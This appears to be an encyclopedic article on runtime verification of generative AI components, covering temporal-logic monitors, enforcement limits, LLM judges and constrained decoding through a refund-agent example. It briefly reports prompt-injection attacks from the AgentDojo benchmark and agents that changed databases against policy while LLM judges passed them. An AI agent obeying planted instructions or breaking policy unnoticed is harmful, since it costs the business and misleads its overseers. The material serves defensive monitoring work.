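# Runtime verification and validation of generative AI components in software systems

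## What does it mean to check a generative component while it runs?

Runtime verification and validation of generative AI components means checking what a generative model produces inside a software system while that system is in use. A generative component is a part of a software system whose output comes from such a model. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output may be an answer to a customer, a record in a fixed data format, a short program, or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as look up an order or send money. Developers test these components before release, but the tests cover only a small part of what the components may later produce. Runtime checks examine the outputs and actions that actually occur.

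Suppose a shop uses an agent for customer service. An agent is an LLM in a loop with tools. It requests a tool call, receives the result and continues from there. This one answers questions about the shop's returns policy and issues refunds. It also sends the accounting software a summary of each case in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and writes small scripts to add up what a customer has paid across several orders. The shop's rule is that the agent may refund an order only within 30 days of delivery, only for up to the amount the customer paid, and only after the customer has confirmed the refund amount.

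### The basic terms

A specification states which outputs or behaviour the system may produce, precisely enough to check them against it. "Be fair to customers" is too vague. The refund rule is almost precise enough, but someone still has to decide whether the price includes shipping and whether the day of delivery counts.

Verification means checking that an output or behaviour meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification and the system serve users' needs. Suppose a refund agent's specification allows refunds only within 30 days, but the law entitles a buyer to her money back when her kettle fails on day 40. An agent that refuses the refund passes verification but fails validation, and checking it against the 30-day rule will not reveal the problem.

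The trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run of the system: the customer's messages, the agent's replies, and each tool call and its result. A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports whether the run satisfies a property, violates it, or leaves it undecided. Engineers often write these properties in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) explains why a monitor needs the "undecided" verdict. A run with no unconfirmed refund so far may still contain one at the next step, so a verdict of "satisfied" would come too early.

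A monitor by itself only detects violations. Enforcement stops, changes or replaces an output or action that would break the specification. Enforcement also makes success harder to measure, because an agent that blocks every refund never breaks the refund rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges enforcement by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking any rule along the way.

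A check can pass a bad output, which is a false accept, or refuse a good one, which is a false reject. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines soundness and completeness by comparing a checker with an imaginary "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. Write D(a) for "the checker accepts behaviour a" and G(a) for "behaviour a is right". A checker is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning it never accepts anything wrong, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning it never refuses anything right. Nobody has the ground truth for a live customer, so builders of formal tools use a narrower definition, under which a checker is sound if everything it accepts meets the formal specification. A checker that is sound in this sense could still approve the refusal on day 40.

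Runtime rules can miss many attacks and also flag many harmless runs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, against five general rules. One rule was that a destructive action needs an earlier approval. On runs by the model GPT-4o, the rules fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, missing 30%. They also fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 38%. These false alarms came from missing data rather than faulty logic, since the recordings contain no approval events and every risky action therefore looked unapproved. In banking tasks, where legitimate work also moves money, the rules fired on 79% of harmless runs.

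### Why testing before release leaves a gap

Customers can type anything, and the agent may read emails or web pages written by strangers. Testers of conventional software group inputs that the program should treat alike, then try a few from each group and take special care at the boundaries. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that there is still no equivalent method for natural-language prompts. Testers can therefore write a long test suite for the shop's agent and still not know how much of the possible input it covers.

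Passing a test once also doesn't guarantee that a component will pass it the next time. An LLM usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same request can yield different outputs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 tool-using tasks. The order of tool calls was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments of the calls varied more (0.69), and the final texts matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Variation in the arguments did not predict failure, largely because the differences were in phrasing, such as a capital letter in a name. In a refund call, however, the amount is an argument, so variation could change how much money is refunded.

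Developers can reduce randomness with a setting called temperature, but a temperature of zero does not make an agent repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 60,000 agent runs, reports that the variation in scores between runs never fell at temperature zero and sometimes rose. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests also affect the output.

The model itself may change after the tests. Suppliers retire model versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), and they sometimes update hosted models without announcing it. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025, including a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests without changing the interface. In their small trial, a database function generated by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test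 for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced change by the supplier, but with three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness could also explain the result. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends staying on a fixed model version where the supplier allows it. Doing so gives control over planned updates, but it would not have prevented the routing error.

Even with fixed inputs and a frozen model, testers need some way to tell a right output from a wrong one. Software engineers call this a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining a reliable one the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a function that recognises leap years. Whoever tests it on 1900 must know that 1900 was not a leap year, which follows from the calendar rule. But there are many good replies to an angry customer with a broken kettle,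 and no list of them. Benchmarks avoid this problem by storing the correct final state of the database for each task, but a deployed service has no such record, as Im (2026) stresses in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*.

Testers have partial remedies. They can ask the agent the same question in two phrasings and check that its decision stays the same, without knowing the right decision. Many runtime checks are partial in a similar way. Software can detect that a refund exceeds the price even when the best reply is unknown.

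### An older field with a new subject

Checking programs as they run is much older than LLMs. The runtime verification research community grew out of a workshop in 2001, according to *Introduction to Runtime Verification* by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues. The field developed from model checking, which automatically examines every possible execution of a mathematical model of a system. Theorem proving also aims to establish that a program is correct, but it uses deduction, as in a mathematical proof.

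Either method can cover all runs in advance, but someone must first build a precise model of the system or the assumptions around it, and model checking often has to examine an enormous number of states. A runtime monitor checks only whether the current run satisfies the property, so it can work on a system whose internals nobody can inspect. However, a run that satisfies the property is no evidence about a different run.

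Runtime verification also differs from testing, in which a tester selects the inputs and usually writes down the expected outputs. A monitor checks the system on whatever inputs users supply, and engineers normally generate the monitor from a specification. Leucker and Schallhart describe building a monitor into the finished product as "testing forever". They recommend it for library code that comes without its source and for systems whose environment nobody can describe precisely.

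A hosted LLM fits both descriptions. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that such models are natural candidates for runtime checks because they are random, opaque and continually updated, which makes formal verification before deployment impractical. The shop can still prove things about the ordinary code around the model, for instance that the payment function rejects negative amounts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accordingly treats runtime verification as a complement to proof before deployment.

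### Where a check can sit

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. The shop has several chances to catch a mistake before the case closes.

The earliest check happens during token generation. At each step as the model writes the JSON summary, constrained decoding removes every token that would break the required format. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that this can guarantee a well-formed record. It doesn't ensure that the values are correct, so a record that lists a refund of 400 euros instead of 40 would still pass.

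Once the output is complete, a program can examine it as a whole. It can easily compare the amount in the JSON record with the order database. Comparing a sentence such as "you have 60 days to return it" with the written policy is harder, because the program must first extract what the sentence claims.

The shop can check a generated script before it has any effect, since it does nothing until the system runs it. Analysis tools can confirm that the script never writes to the order table, and a program verifier may prove that the script's total never exceeds the customer's payments. This is possible because a program, unlike an English reply, has an exact meaning. According to the survey by Dantas and colleagues, theorem proving offers the highest level of assurance, but so far only for agents that work through code.

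The next step is the refund. A check at the tool boundary holds the refund call, compares its arguments with the order record, and either releases or refuses it. Im uses the word "commit" for the moment when the database changes. A wrong refund is only a proposal until the commit, after which the shop has to ask for its money back.

Some faults can be detected only by checking the whole trace, because they don't appear in any single output or call. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes two runs that end in the same answer, although the agent skipped the required lookups in one of them. A check on the final answer cannot distinguish the two runs. Kekatos and colleagues describe a money transfer that is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, which is recorded only earlier in the trace.

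A trace monitor can check a run online, as it happens, or offline, from the stored log. Offline monitoring helps with audits but comes too late to prevent harm, and even an online monitor may have little time to act. In the AgentDojo replay, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52% of the successful attacks, typically one call earlier. In another 18%, a rule fired only at the harmful call, so a monitor would have had to block that call.

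### What a pass is worth

Judging how far to trust a check's verdict requires knowing more than the check's position. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend the verdict. For generative components, the answer is usually a proof, a statistic or another model's opinion.

A proof relative to a formal specification is the strongest of these. If a verifier proves that the script's total never exceeds the customer's payments, the result holds for every input within the proof's assumptions. The proof does not show that the specification matches what the shop intends. If the payments table still lists a charge that the bank has since reversed, the refund will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

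A statistical bound describes a population of outputs. If staff grade 300 randomly chosen policy answers and find no errors, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. A true error rate of p would produce an error-free sample with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The bound does not show whether a particular customer got a correct answer, and it no longer applies if the questions or the model change. A limit on an error rate is also a different kind of requirement from a rule about the order of events. *SoK* observes that limiting an error rate over a rolling window needs arithmetic that basic temporal logic lacks. Ferrando sees a role for statistical monitoring where deterministic guarantees cannot be obtained.

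The easiest way to check a generative component is to prompt another LLM, called a judge, to read the transcript and return pass or fail. Im tried this on 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations. The judge repeated its verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which the agent changed the database against policy, for instance by cancelling a booking it should have left alone. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on the set-up. A stronger judge passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations.

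A simple rule did better, catching all 11 of the same cases. It compared whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. The comparison somewhat favoured the rule, because it took the expected behaviour from the benchmark's annotations, while a live shop would have to work that out from its own policy. Eleven cases is also a small sample. But the gap between 98.2% and 56.2% is hard to dismiss, and it shows that a judge's consistency is poor evidence of its accuracy.

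Mughal and Bilal distinguish how a checker reaches its verdict from what gives the verdict authority. A judge that applies the shop's written policy bases its verdict on a document that others can inspect, while a judge without one relies only on what the model absorbed in training. Just over half of the 83 studies in their review reached verdicts without a specification. Mughal and Bilal rank the sources of authority by arguing about which are easier to defend, so their ranking doesn't measure error rates. Im's stronger judge, for example, was given the policy and still marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

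A single check can also combine these kinds of assurance. For example, an LLM may translate the agent's reply into logic, and a solver then proves that the translation obeys the refund rule. If the LLM mistranslates the reply, it can still pass with a valid proof. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

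## Which requirements can be decided by watching a single run?

A monitor can decide a requirement only if some finite sequence of events is enough to show that it has been met or violated. If a shop forbids refunding the same order twice, a monitor can report a violation as soon as the second refund is issued, because nothing that happens later can undo it. If the shop instead promises that every customer will eventually get an answer, a monitor can't report a violation while a customer is waiting, because the answer may still come. Defining this distinction precisely requires a temporal logic.

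### Temporal logic

The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. An LTL formula starts from atomic propositions, simple statements that are true or false at each step of a trace. For example, *refund* is true at a step where the agent issues a refund. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Temporal operators connect a step with later ones. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use these four:

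- X p: p is true at the next step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("p until q"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

The formula ¬refund U confirm is slightly too strong for "no refund before the customer confirms". U ("until") requires its second part to happen eventually, so a run in which the customer never confirms and never gets a refund would wrongly count as a violation.

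Such rules are easier to state by looking backwards. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, describe a version of LTL with past-time operators, which they developed for testing NASA software. "Previously p" means that p was true one step ago. "Once p" means that p is true now or was true at some earlier step. "p since q" means that q was true at some step up to now, and p has been true at every step after it. For a single order, the shop's rule about confirmation and repeat refunds becomes:

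G ( refund → ( once confirm ∧ ¬ previously once refund ) )

In words, whenever the agent issues a refund, the customer has already confirmed and no refund came earlier.

Past-time operators also take little memory and computation to monitor, because their current value depends only on the current event and on values from the previous step. "Once p" is true now if p is true or if "once p" was true one step ago. "p since q" is true now if q is true, or if p is true and "p since q" was true one step ago. A monitor can therefore discard each event after reading it. The programs that Havelund and Roşu generate store two bits for each part of the formula, however long the trace becomes.

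### Building a monitor for the refund rule

The refund rule needs only two stored bits per order. C records whether the customer has confirmed, and R records whether the agent has issued a refund. Both start at 0. (The amount and the 30-day limit need no memory of the trace, since the shop can check them against the order record.) When an event arrives, the monitor does two things:

1. If the event is a refund and either C = 0 or R = 1, it reports a violation.
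2. It sets C to 1 if the event is a confirmation, and R to 1 if the event is a refund. Otherwise the bits keep their values.

On the trace look-up, confirm, refund, refund, the monitor behaves as follows.

| Event | C, R before | Check | C, R after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look-up | 0, 0 | not a refund | 0, 0 | undecided |
| confirm | 0, 0 | not a refund | 1, 0 | undecided |
| refund | 1, 0 | confirmed, no earlier refund | 1, 1 | undecided |
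| refund | 1, 1 | earlier refund exists | 1, 1 | false |

The monitor has to check the rule before it updates R. If it set R first, it would count the first refund as its own predecessor and reject it. Havelund and Roşu's definition of "previously" can cause a similar error, because it treats the first step of a trace as if the same state had also held before monitoring began. Under that definition, a plain "at most one refund" rule would fail on any trace that opens with a refund. They also mention an alternative definition that makes "previously" false at the first step, and the refund rule needs that version.

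The bit C also stays at 1 if the agent changes the amount after the customer confirms. For example, the customer might confirm a refund of 40 euros, and the agent might then revise the offer to 25 and pay that out without the customer's agreement. The "since" operator fixes this. If *quote* is true whenever the agent states a new amount, the rule can require "¬quote since confirm" at each refund. The monitor then sets C to 1 on a confirmation and back to 0 on a new quote.

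The verdicts in the table follow Bauer and colleagues' definition. After a finite trace u, a formula is true if every possible continuation of u satisfies it, false if none does, and undecided otherwise. Under this definition, the refund monitor can never report "true".

Bauer and colleagues also show how to build a monitor from any LTL formula automatically. Their method constructs two state machines, one that accepts the infinite traces satisfying the formula and one that accepts the traces violating it. It treats a state as a dead end if the machine can't accept any infinite trace from there. The monitor runs both machines on the incoming events. Once the first machine has only dead ends left, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the verdict is "false". If this happens to the second machine, the verdict is "true". The monitor gives each verdict at the earliest event that determines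 it. In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but for 54 formulas from a collection of real specifications, the number of states was in the same range as the formula's length.

### When no verdict ever comes

The method produced a useful monitor for those 54 of the collection's 97 usable formulas. No finite trace could satisfy or violate the other 43, so their monitors had a single state that always output "undecided".

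The distinction between safety and liveness explains most such cases. A finite trace is a bad prefix if every continuation of it violates the property, and a good prefix if every continuation satisfies it. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. The refund rule is a safety property, and the four-event trace in the example is a bad prefix for it. A property is a co-safety property if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. "The agent eventually looks up the order" is a co-safety property, because one look-up satisfies it regardless of what happens afterwards. Any finite trace can be extended to satisfy a liveness property, so liveness properties have no bad prefixes.

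*Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) gives "every request is eventually answered", or G(request → F answer), as an example of a property that no monitor can decide. Suppose an agent's trace so far is request, answer, request. The run satisfies the property if the agent answers the second request and all later ones, and violates it if the agent never answers again. Any finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies the property or in a way that violates it, so the verdict remains "undecided" however long the monitor waits.

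The shop can usually replace such a promise with a safety property, such as "the agent answers every request within ten events" or "no case closes while a request is unanswered". A run that violates either property does so at a definite moment. Neither property means quite the same as the original, but both are probably closer to what the shop wanted, since an answer after three years would satisfy the original formula.

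For some properties that are neither safety nor co-safety, a monitor can still reach a verdict on some runs. A widely used definition, which Bauer credits to Pnueli and Zaks, calls a property monitorable if every finite trace u has some finite continuation v such that uv is a good or bad prefix, so a verdict always remains possible. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, consider the property "failure never occurs and success eventually does". A monitor can report "false" as soon as a failure occurs, so the property meets the definition. But the monitor will miss a run that violates the property only because success never occurs.

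Aceto and colleagues therefore treat monitorability as a matter of degree. Every property has a sound monitor, since a monitor that never gives a verdict is never wrong. A more useful monitor can give a verdict on at least some traces, and a stronger one can still reach a verdict from any point in a run. For a safety property, a monitor can catch every violation. The strongest requirement is that a monitor catch every violation and also recognise every satisfying run. If traces may be finite or infinite, only trivial properties can meet this requirement, because the empty trace already either satisfies or violates the property. The monitor must therefore give its verdict before anything has happened, and since verdicts are irrevocable, every run gets the same one.

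These definitions let the shop test a rule before relying on it. Once a tool has built the monitor, it can search for an "undecided" state from which no verdict is reachable. Bauer proves that no quick test based on the formula's wording alone exists (the problem is PSPACE-complete), but the small monitors above suggest that this rarely matters for short rules. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) instead changes the logic's semantics so that fewer formulas stay undecided forever.

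### From detecting a violation to preventing it

A monitor that detects the second refund must also stop it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that check each step before a program takes it and halt the program if the step would break the rule. It models them as security automata, state machines that reject an event when they have no transition for it. The refund monitor fits this model because, after one refund, it has no transition for another.

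Schneider proves that a monitor whose only action is to halt a run can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has access only to the steps taken so far. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must halt it even if later steps would have repaired the problem, because the run might end there. It must also reject every bad run after finitely many steps. Any property that can be enforced under these two conditions is a safety property.

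In one of his examples, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop. Similarly, the shop's monitor can block refunds that break the rule but cannot ensure that a customer with a valid claim gets her money.

A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce every safety property. "The agent replies within 24 hours" is violated at a definite moment, but the deadline still passes if the monitor halts the agent. If the limit is set in agent steps instead of hours, halting does enforce it, though the customer still has no reply.

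*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can also suppress or insert actions, which lets them enforce more rules. It sets two conditions for proper enforcement. Soundness means that every run the monitor outputs obeys the rule. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule, which excludes a monitor that blocks everything.

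Suppose the shop requires an accounting record after each refund. A run breaks this rule from the refund until the record is written, so a monitor that can only halt the run would have to forbid the refund. An edit automaton can hold the refund back, let the agent carry on as if it had gone through, and release both actions once the agent has written the record. A follow-up paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proves that this technique works for renewal properties, in which an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are rules about completed transactions.

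"Every request is eventually answered" does not qualify if requests overlap. If each new customer writes in before the agent has answered the previous one, at least one request is always outstanding, even if every request eventually gets an answer. A monitor that holds everything back until no request is outstanding would then never release anything.

Holding an action back also requires that nothing outside the monitor's control has to respond to it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then block the email. The refund example fails in the same way if the accounting record needs a reference number from the bank.

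### Requirements that need more than one run

Suppose two customers receive kettles with the same scratch. The agent gives one a refund and the other a 10% discount, and the returns policy allows either. If the shop wants customers with the same facts to get the same answer, the agent has failed to meet that requirement. But a monitor that reads one run at a time has to accept both runs, because each would be fine if everyone else with a scratched kettle got the same answer as that customer.

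Schneider argues that a requirement not to leak secret information concerns a set of runs, because whether a secret influences a program's output depends on what the output would have been in other runs. Researchers now call such requirements hyperproperties.

The shop can partly get around the problem by merging all conversations into one long trace and storing every decision with the facts behind it. It could then detect a violation when two customers with the same facts get different answers. But this covers only customers who wrote in. To find out whether the agent would have treated the same customer differently under another name, the shop would have to run the agent again with the name changed.

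A monitor can also ensure equal treatment by checking each run separately against a stricter rule, which requires every decision to match a fixed table that assigns one outcome to each set of facts. Schneider observes that monitors against information leaks also enforce a stronger rule than the one intended. In the shop's case, the stricter rule removes the discretion that the policy gave the agent.

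### Counting, and the limits of checking programs

Error rates pose a different difficulty. LTL can express the rule "at most two of any 100 consecutive answers are wrong", but only by listing every pattern of three errors that fits in the window. With the first error fixed at the start, there are 4,851 ways to place the other two. The rule "at most 2% of all answers so far are wrong" is harder still to track, because the number of errors it allows grows without limit and no fixed set of bits can record it. Schneider gives a similar example, a rule about a running total, which needs ever more memory, but he doubts that this matters in practice. An ordinary program can track the error rate with two counters, but it goes beyond LTL, so the guarantees about automatically built monitors no longer apply.

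The scripts that the agent writes present a more fundamental obstacle. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no checker can read a script and correctly decide, for every script, whether running it would ever change the shop's order table. The theorem applies to any yes-or-no question about what a program does, rather than how its text looks, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

No perfect checker can exist, because it would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. If we add a last line that changes the order table to a program that otherwise leaves it alone, the new script changes the table exactly when the original program finishes. So a checker that never accepts a harmful script must refuse some harmless ones or sometimes fail to answer.

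This limit still leaves room for useful checks. A checker can be right about nearly all the short scripts an agent writes to add up payments. The shop can also run a script on a copy of the data, with a time limit, and see what it does. A monitor can block the script when it tries to change the order table. Ligatti and colleagues cite a proof that monitors with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more properties than analysis before the run can.

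### Deciding whether the customer confirmed

The discussion so far assumes that the monitor receives events such as *confirm* and *refund*. Other software has to produce these events, and the theory doesn't help if they are wrong. Connecting a formula's propositions to what actually happened is called the grounding problem.

This problem also arises in systems without a language model. Schneider discusses the rule "send no messages after reading a file", which works only if the proposition *send* covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. Similarly, the shop's agent might compensate a customer with store credit or a price adjustment. If *refund* covers only calls to the payment function, the customer could be compensated twice without the monitor detecting a violation. A monitor that reads only the agent's trace would also miss a refund that an employee issues by hand.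 The opposite error, a false violation, occurs when the system doesn't record a required event, as with the missing approvals in the AgentDojo replay.

Language makes grounding much harder. Suppose the agent offers 40 euros and the customer replies "yes, but wasn't it 45?" or "fine, whatever you people say". A search for the word "yes" would accept the first reply and miss the second. The shop could have an LLM classify each message instead, but then an exact formula would take the LLM's guess as its input.

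The refund rule makes this worse, because "once confirm" stays true for the rest of the run after a single false detection. If the classifier wrongly detects a confirmation in 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false confirmation in a 20-message conversation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The monitor would then allow an unconfirmed refund even though its logic is correct. Resetting the bit at each new quote helps, because a false confirmation then lasts only until the next quote.

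There is also little theory about how to turn a sentence into a checkable claim. *SoK* reviewed 121 works relevant to fact-checking and found none that formally specifies this step. Existing tools can replace "it" with "the kettle" so that a sentence makes sense by itself, but they do not identify the time period or quantity it refers to. If the agent writes "you have 30 days", a checker still has to determine whether the count starts at purchase or at delivery. Translating the shop's written policy into formulas raises similar questions, and Ferrando warns against accepting formal properties written by an LLM without validating them.

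The shop can show the customer the amount next to a button and define *confirm* as a click on that button, so that no software has to interpret a message. But for propositions about the agent's own writing, such as "this reply promises a refund", a program has to interpret the text before any monitor can check it.

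## Can a model be prevented from producing invalid output in the first place?

Constrained decoding can prevent errors in the output's form, but not in its content. It blocks tokens that would break the required format as the model writes, so any JSON record that the shop's agent completes will parse.

### Masking tokens one step at a time

The developer first defines which outputs are valid. For JSON, the developer usually does this with a schema, which lists the required fields and each one's type. Software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates only valid texts and can generate all of them. As the model writes, a parser tracks the current position in the grammar.

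Suppose the model has written `{"order": 5127, "refund": ` and the schema requires the refund to be a whole number. The next token then comes about as follows:

1. The parser's state implies that a number must come next.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, say 0.5 to `40`, 0.1 to `45` and 0.4 to a quotation mark, which would begin a text value such as "40 euros".
3. The decoder sets the probability of every token that cannot lead to a valid record to zero. This step is the mask, and here it removes the quotation mark.
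4. The decoder divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.6, so that they add up to 1 again. This step is called renormalisation, and it gives 0.83 for `40` and 0.17 for `45`.
5. The decoder draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and updates the parser's state.

Write p(t | s) for the probability that the model gives token t after the text s, and V(s) for the set of tokens that the grammar allows there. A token is in V(s) if at least one valid text begins with s followed by t. The masked probability is

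q(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z(s) if t is in V(s), and 0 otherwise,

where Z(s) is the total probability of the tokens in V(s).

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) explains why the result must be valid. The decoder starts with empty text, which can still become a valid record. At each step it allows only tokens that keep a valid record possible, and it allows the end-of-output token only when the record is complete. An ordinary JSON parser can't supply the mask of allowed tokens because it rejects every unfinished record, including those the model could still complete.

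### Split symbols and unfinished records

A grammar describes whole symbols, such as a number, a bracket or a field name, but the model's tokens are fragments of text that may cover part of a symbol or span several. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language for operations on bits, with the operators `bvand`, `bvor` and `bvlshr`. After the model has written `bv`, the parser's state has not changed, because no operator is complete yet. The decoder therefore also needs the state of the lexer, which groups characters into symbols and records that all three operators are still possible.

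Working out which tokens fit which symbols takes time. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) found in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that earlier methods either spent more than a second per token on the mask or needed over 30 minutes to prepare a lookup table for each grammar. Their method prepares a grammar 17.71 times faster than existing approaches and is about as fast as the best of them during generation. Faster preparation matters to a developer who wants a new grammar for every request.

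If the decoder computes the mask exactly, it always has a valid token to choose, since the vocabulary includes all common single characters. But the output can still be invalid if it reaches its length limit before it is complete. For example, a JSON grammar may let a model open lists inside lists indefinitely, and the mask allows each opening bracket because a closing bracket could still follow.

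In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for 100 JSON records of at most 120 tokens each. With four common masking tools, between 88% and 96% of the outputs parsed. Masking hardly improved on the 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs that parsed without it. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens barely increased the share of records that matched the schema.

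Their method computes how many tokens each parser state needs to reach a complete record. The decoder then excludes any token that would make it impossible to finish the record within the token limit. In their tests on JSON, database queries and temporal-logic formulas, all outputs were valid. The method took about 4 seconds per JSON record on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.6 seconds for the fastest masking tool. Preparing the grammar for database queries took 3 hours and 40 minutes. A team that uses ordinary masking can at least check whether generation ended on its own or hit the limit.

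### From syntax to types

The mask can enforce more than a grammar if software can decide whether an unfinished text still has a valid completion. The Agent-C system, for example, constrains tool calls with temporal rules. For generated programs, a natural next step is to enforce type rules. A type, such as number or text, determines what a program may do with a value, and many compilers reject programs that break these rules.

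Mündler and colleagues built a type-constrained decoder for a large part of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. In one of their examples, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` takes text. A grammar would allow a comma next, but the program would then fail to compile. The type-constrained decoder searches for operations that turn a number into text. It finds `.toString()`, so it allows a full stop and rules out the comma. CodeLlama 34B made this mistake without the constraint and wrote `num.toString()` with it.

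Checking the types for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. In tests, this took more than five minutes on every task. The decoder instead draws one token, checks only that token, and draws again if it fails. With the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from a description, type constraints cut compile errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. A perfect syntax constraint would have cut them by only 9.0% and 4.8%, since most of the errors were type errors. Because the prototype doesn't cover all of TypeScript, the researchers kept the programs that already compiled and regenerated only those that failed.

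The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5% relative to the original share. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The gain was 37% when the task was to repair a program that did not compile. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP. Within the Gemma family, the larger models made fewer compile errors to begin with, so newer models would probably gain less on tasks this easy.

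Some compile errors remained because the model never finished writing the program. When the decoder stopped CodeLlama from calling a sorting function on a number, the model converted the number to text and kept adding conversions until it reached the output limit. In the shop's scripts, a type constraint would prevent a customer's name from being used where a payment belongs, but it wouldn't stop a payment from being counted twice.

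Any such constraint requires access to the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Mündler and colleagues point out that commercial suppliers return only the sampled tokens, so customers depend on the constraints the supplier builds in, usually JSON schemas.

### How masking shifts the odds

Masking also changes which valid outputs the model tends to produce. Suppose only the texts AA and BB are valid. The model writes A first with probability 0.9 and B first with probability 0.1. After A, it writes another A with probability only 0.01, and after B, it writes another B with probability 0.9.

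At the first step the mask removes nothing, because both letters can begin a valid text. So the decoder picks A 90% of the time, and after that the mask allows only AA. Without the mask, though, the model would write BB ten times as often as AA.

| Output | No mask | Mask | Model's own distribution, restricted to valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| BB | 9% | 10% | 91% |
| invalid | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

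Something similar could happen in the shop's records if the status field allows only "approved in full" and "passed to staff", but the model would usually write "approved in part". After the model writes "approved", the mask leaves only "in full". The record then grants a full refund, which the model would hardly ever have written without the mask.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, named and formalised the problem of avoiding this distortion. The goal is to sample valid texts in proportion to the model's own probabilities, as in the last column of the table. To do so, the decoder has to choose each token with probability proportional to

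p(t | s) × c(st),

where c(st) is the chance that the model, writing freely after s and t, ends with a valid text. Ordinary masking in effect sets c to 1 whenever it is above 0. In the example, c(A) is 0.01 and c(B) is 0.9. The weights at the first step are then 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B, which gives B its 91%.

The distortion also appears with real models. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. Their grammar allowed 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. Without the constraint, Mixtral followed the instruction about 90% of the time. When masking enforced the grammar, only 30% of its outputs ended in 1, because any output that began with 0 had to continue as 00000.

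Computing c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is infeasible for a real model. The simplest exact alternative is to let the model write without constraints, discard invalid texts and try again. This takes about ten attempts per valid text in the two-letter example and could take millions under a strict grammar.

Park and colleagues propose an algorithm called ASAp that learns from earlier attempts. It starts with c = 1, like ordinary masking. If the first output is AA, the algorithm records that 99% of the probability after A leads to invalid text and lowers c(A) to 0.01. On the next attempt, the weights are 0.009 for A and 0.1 for B, so the output starts with B 92% of the time. Once BB has also appeared, c(B) drops to 0.9 and the probabilities are exact.

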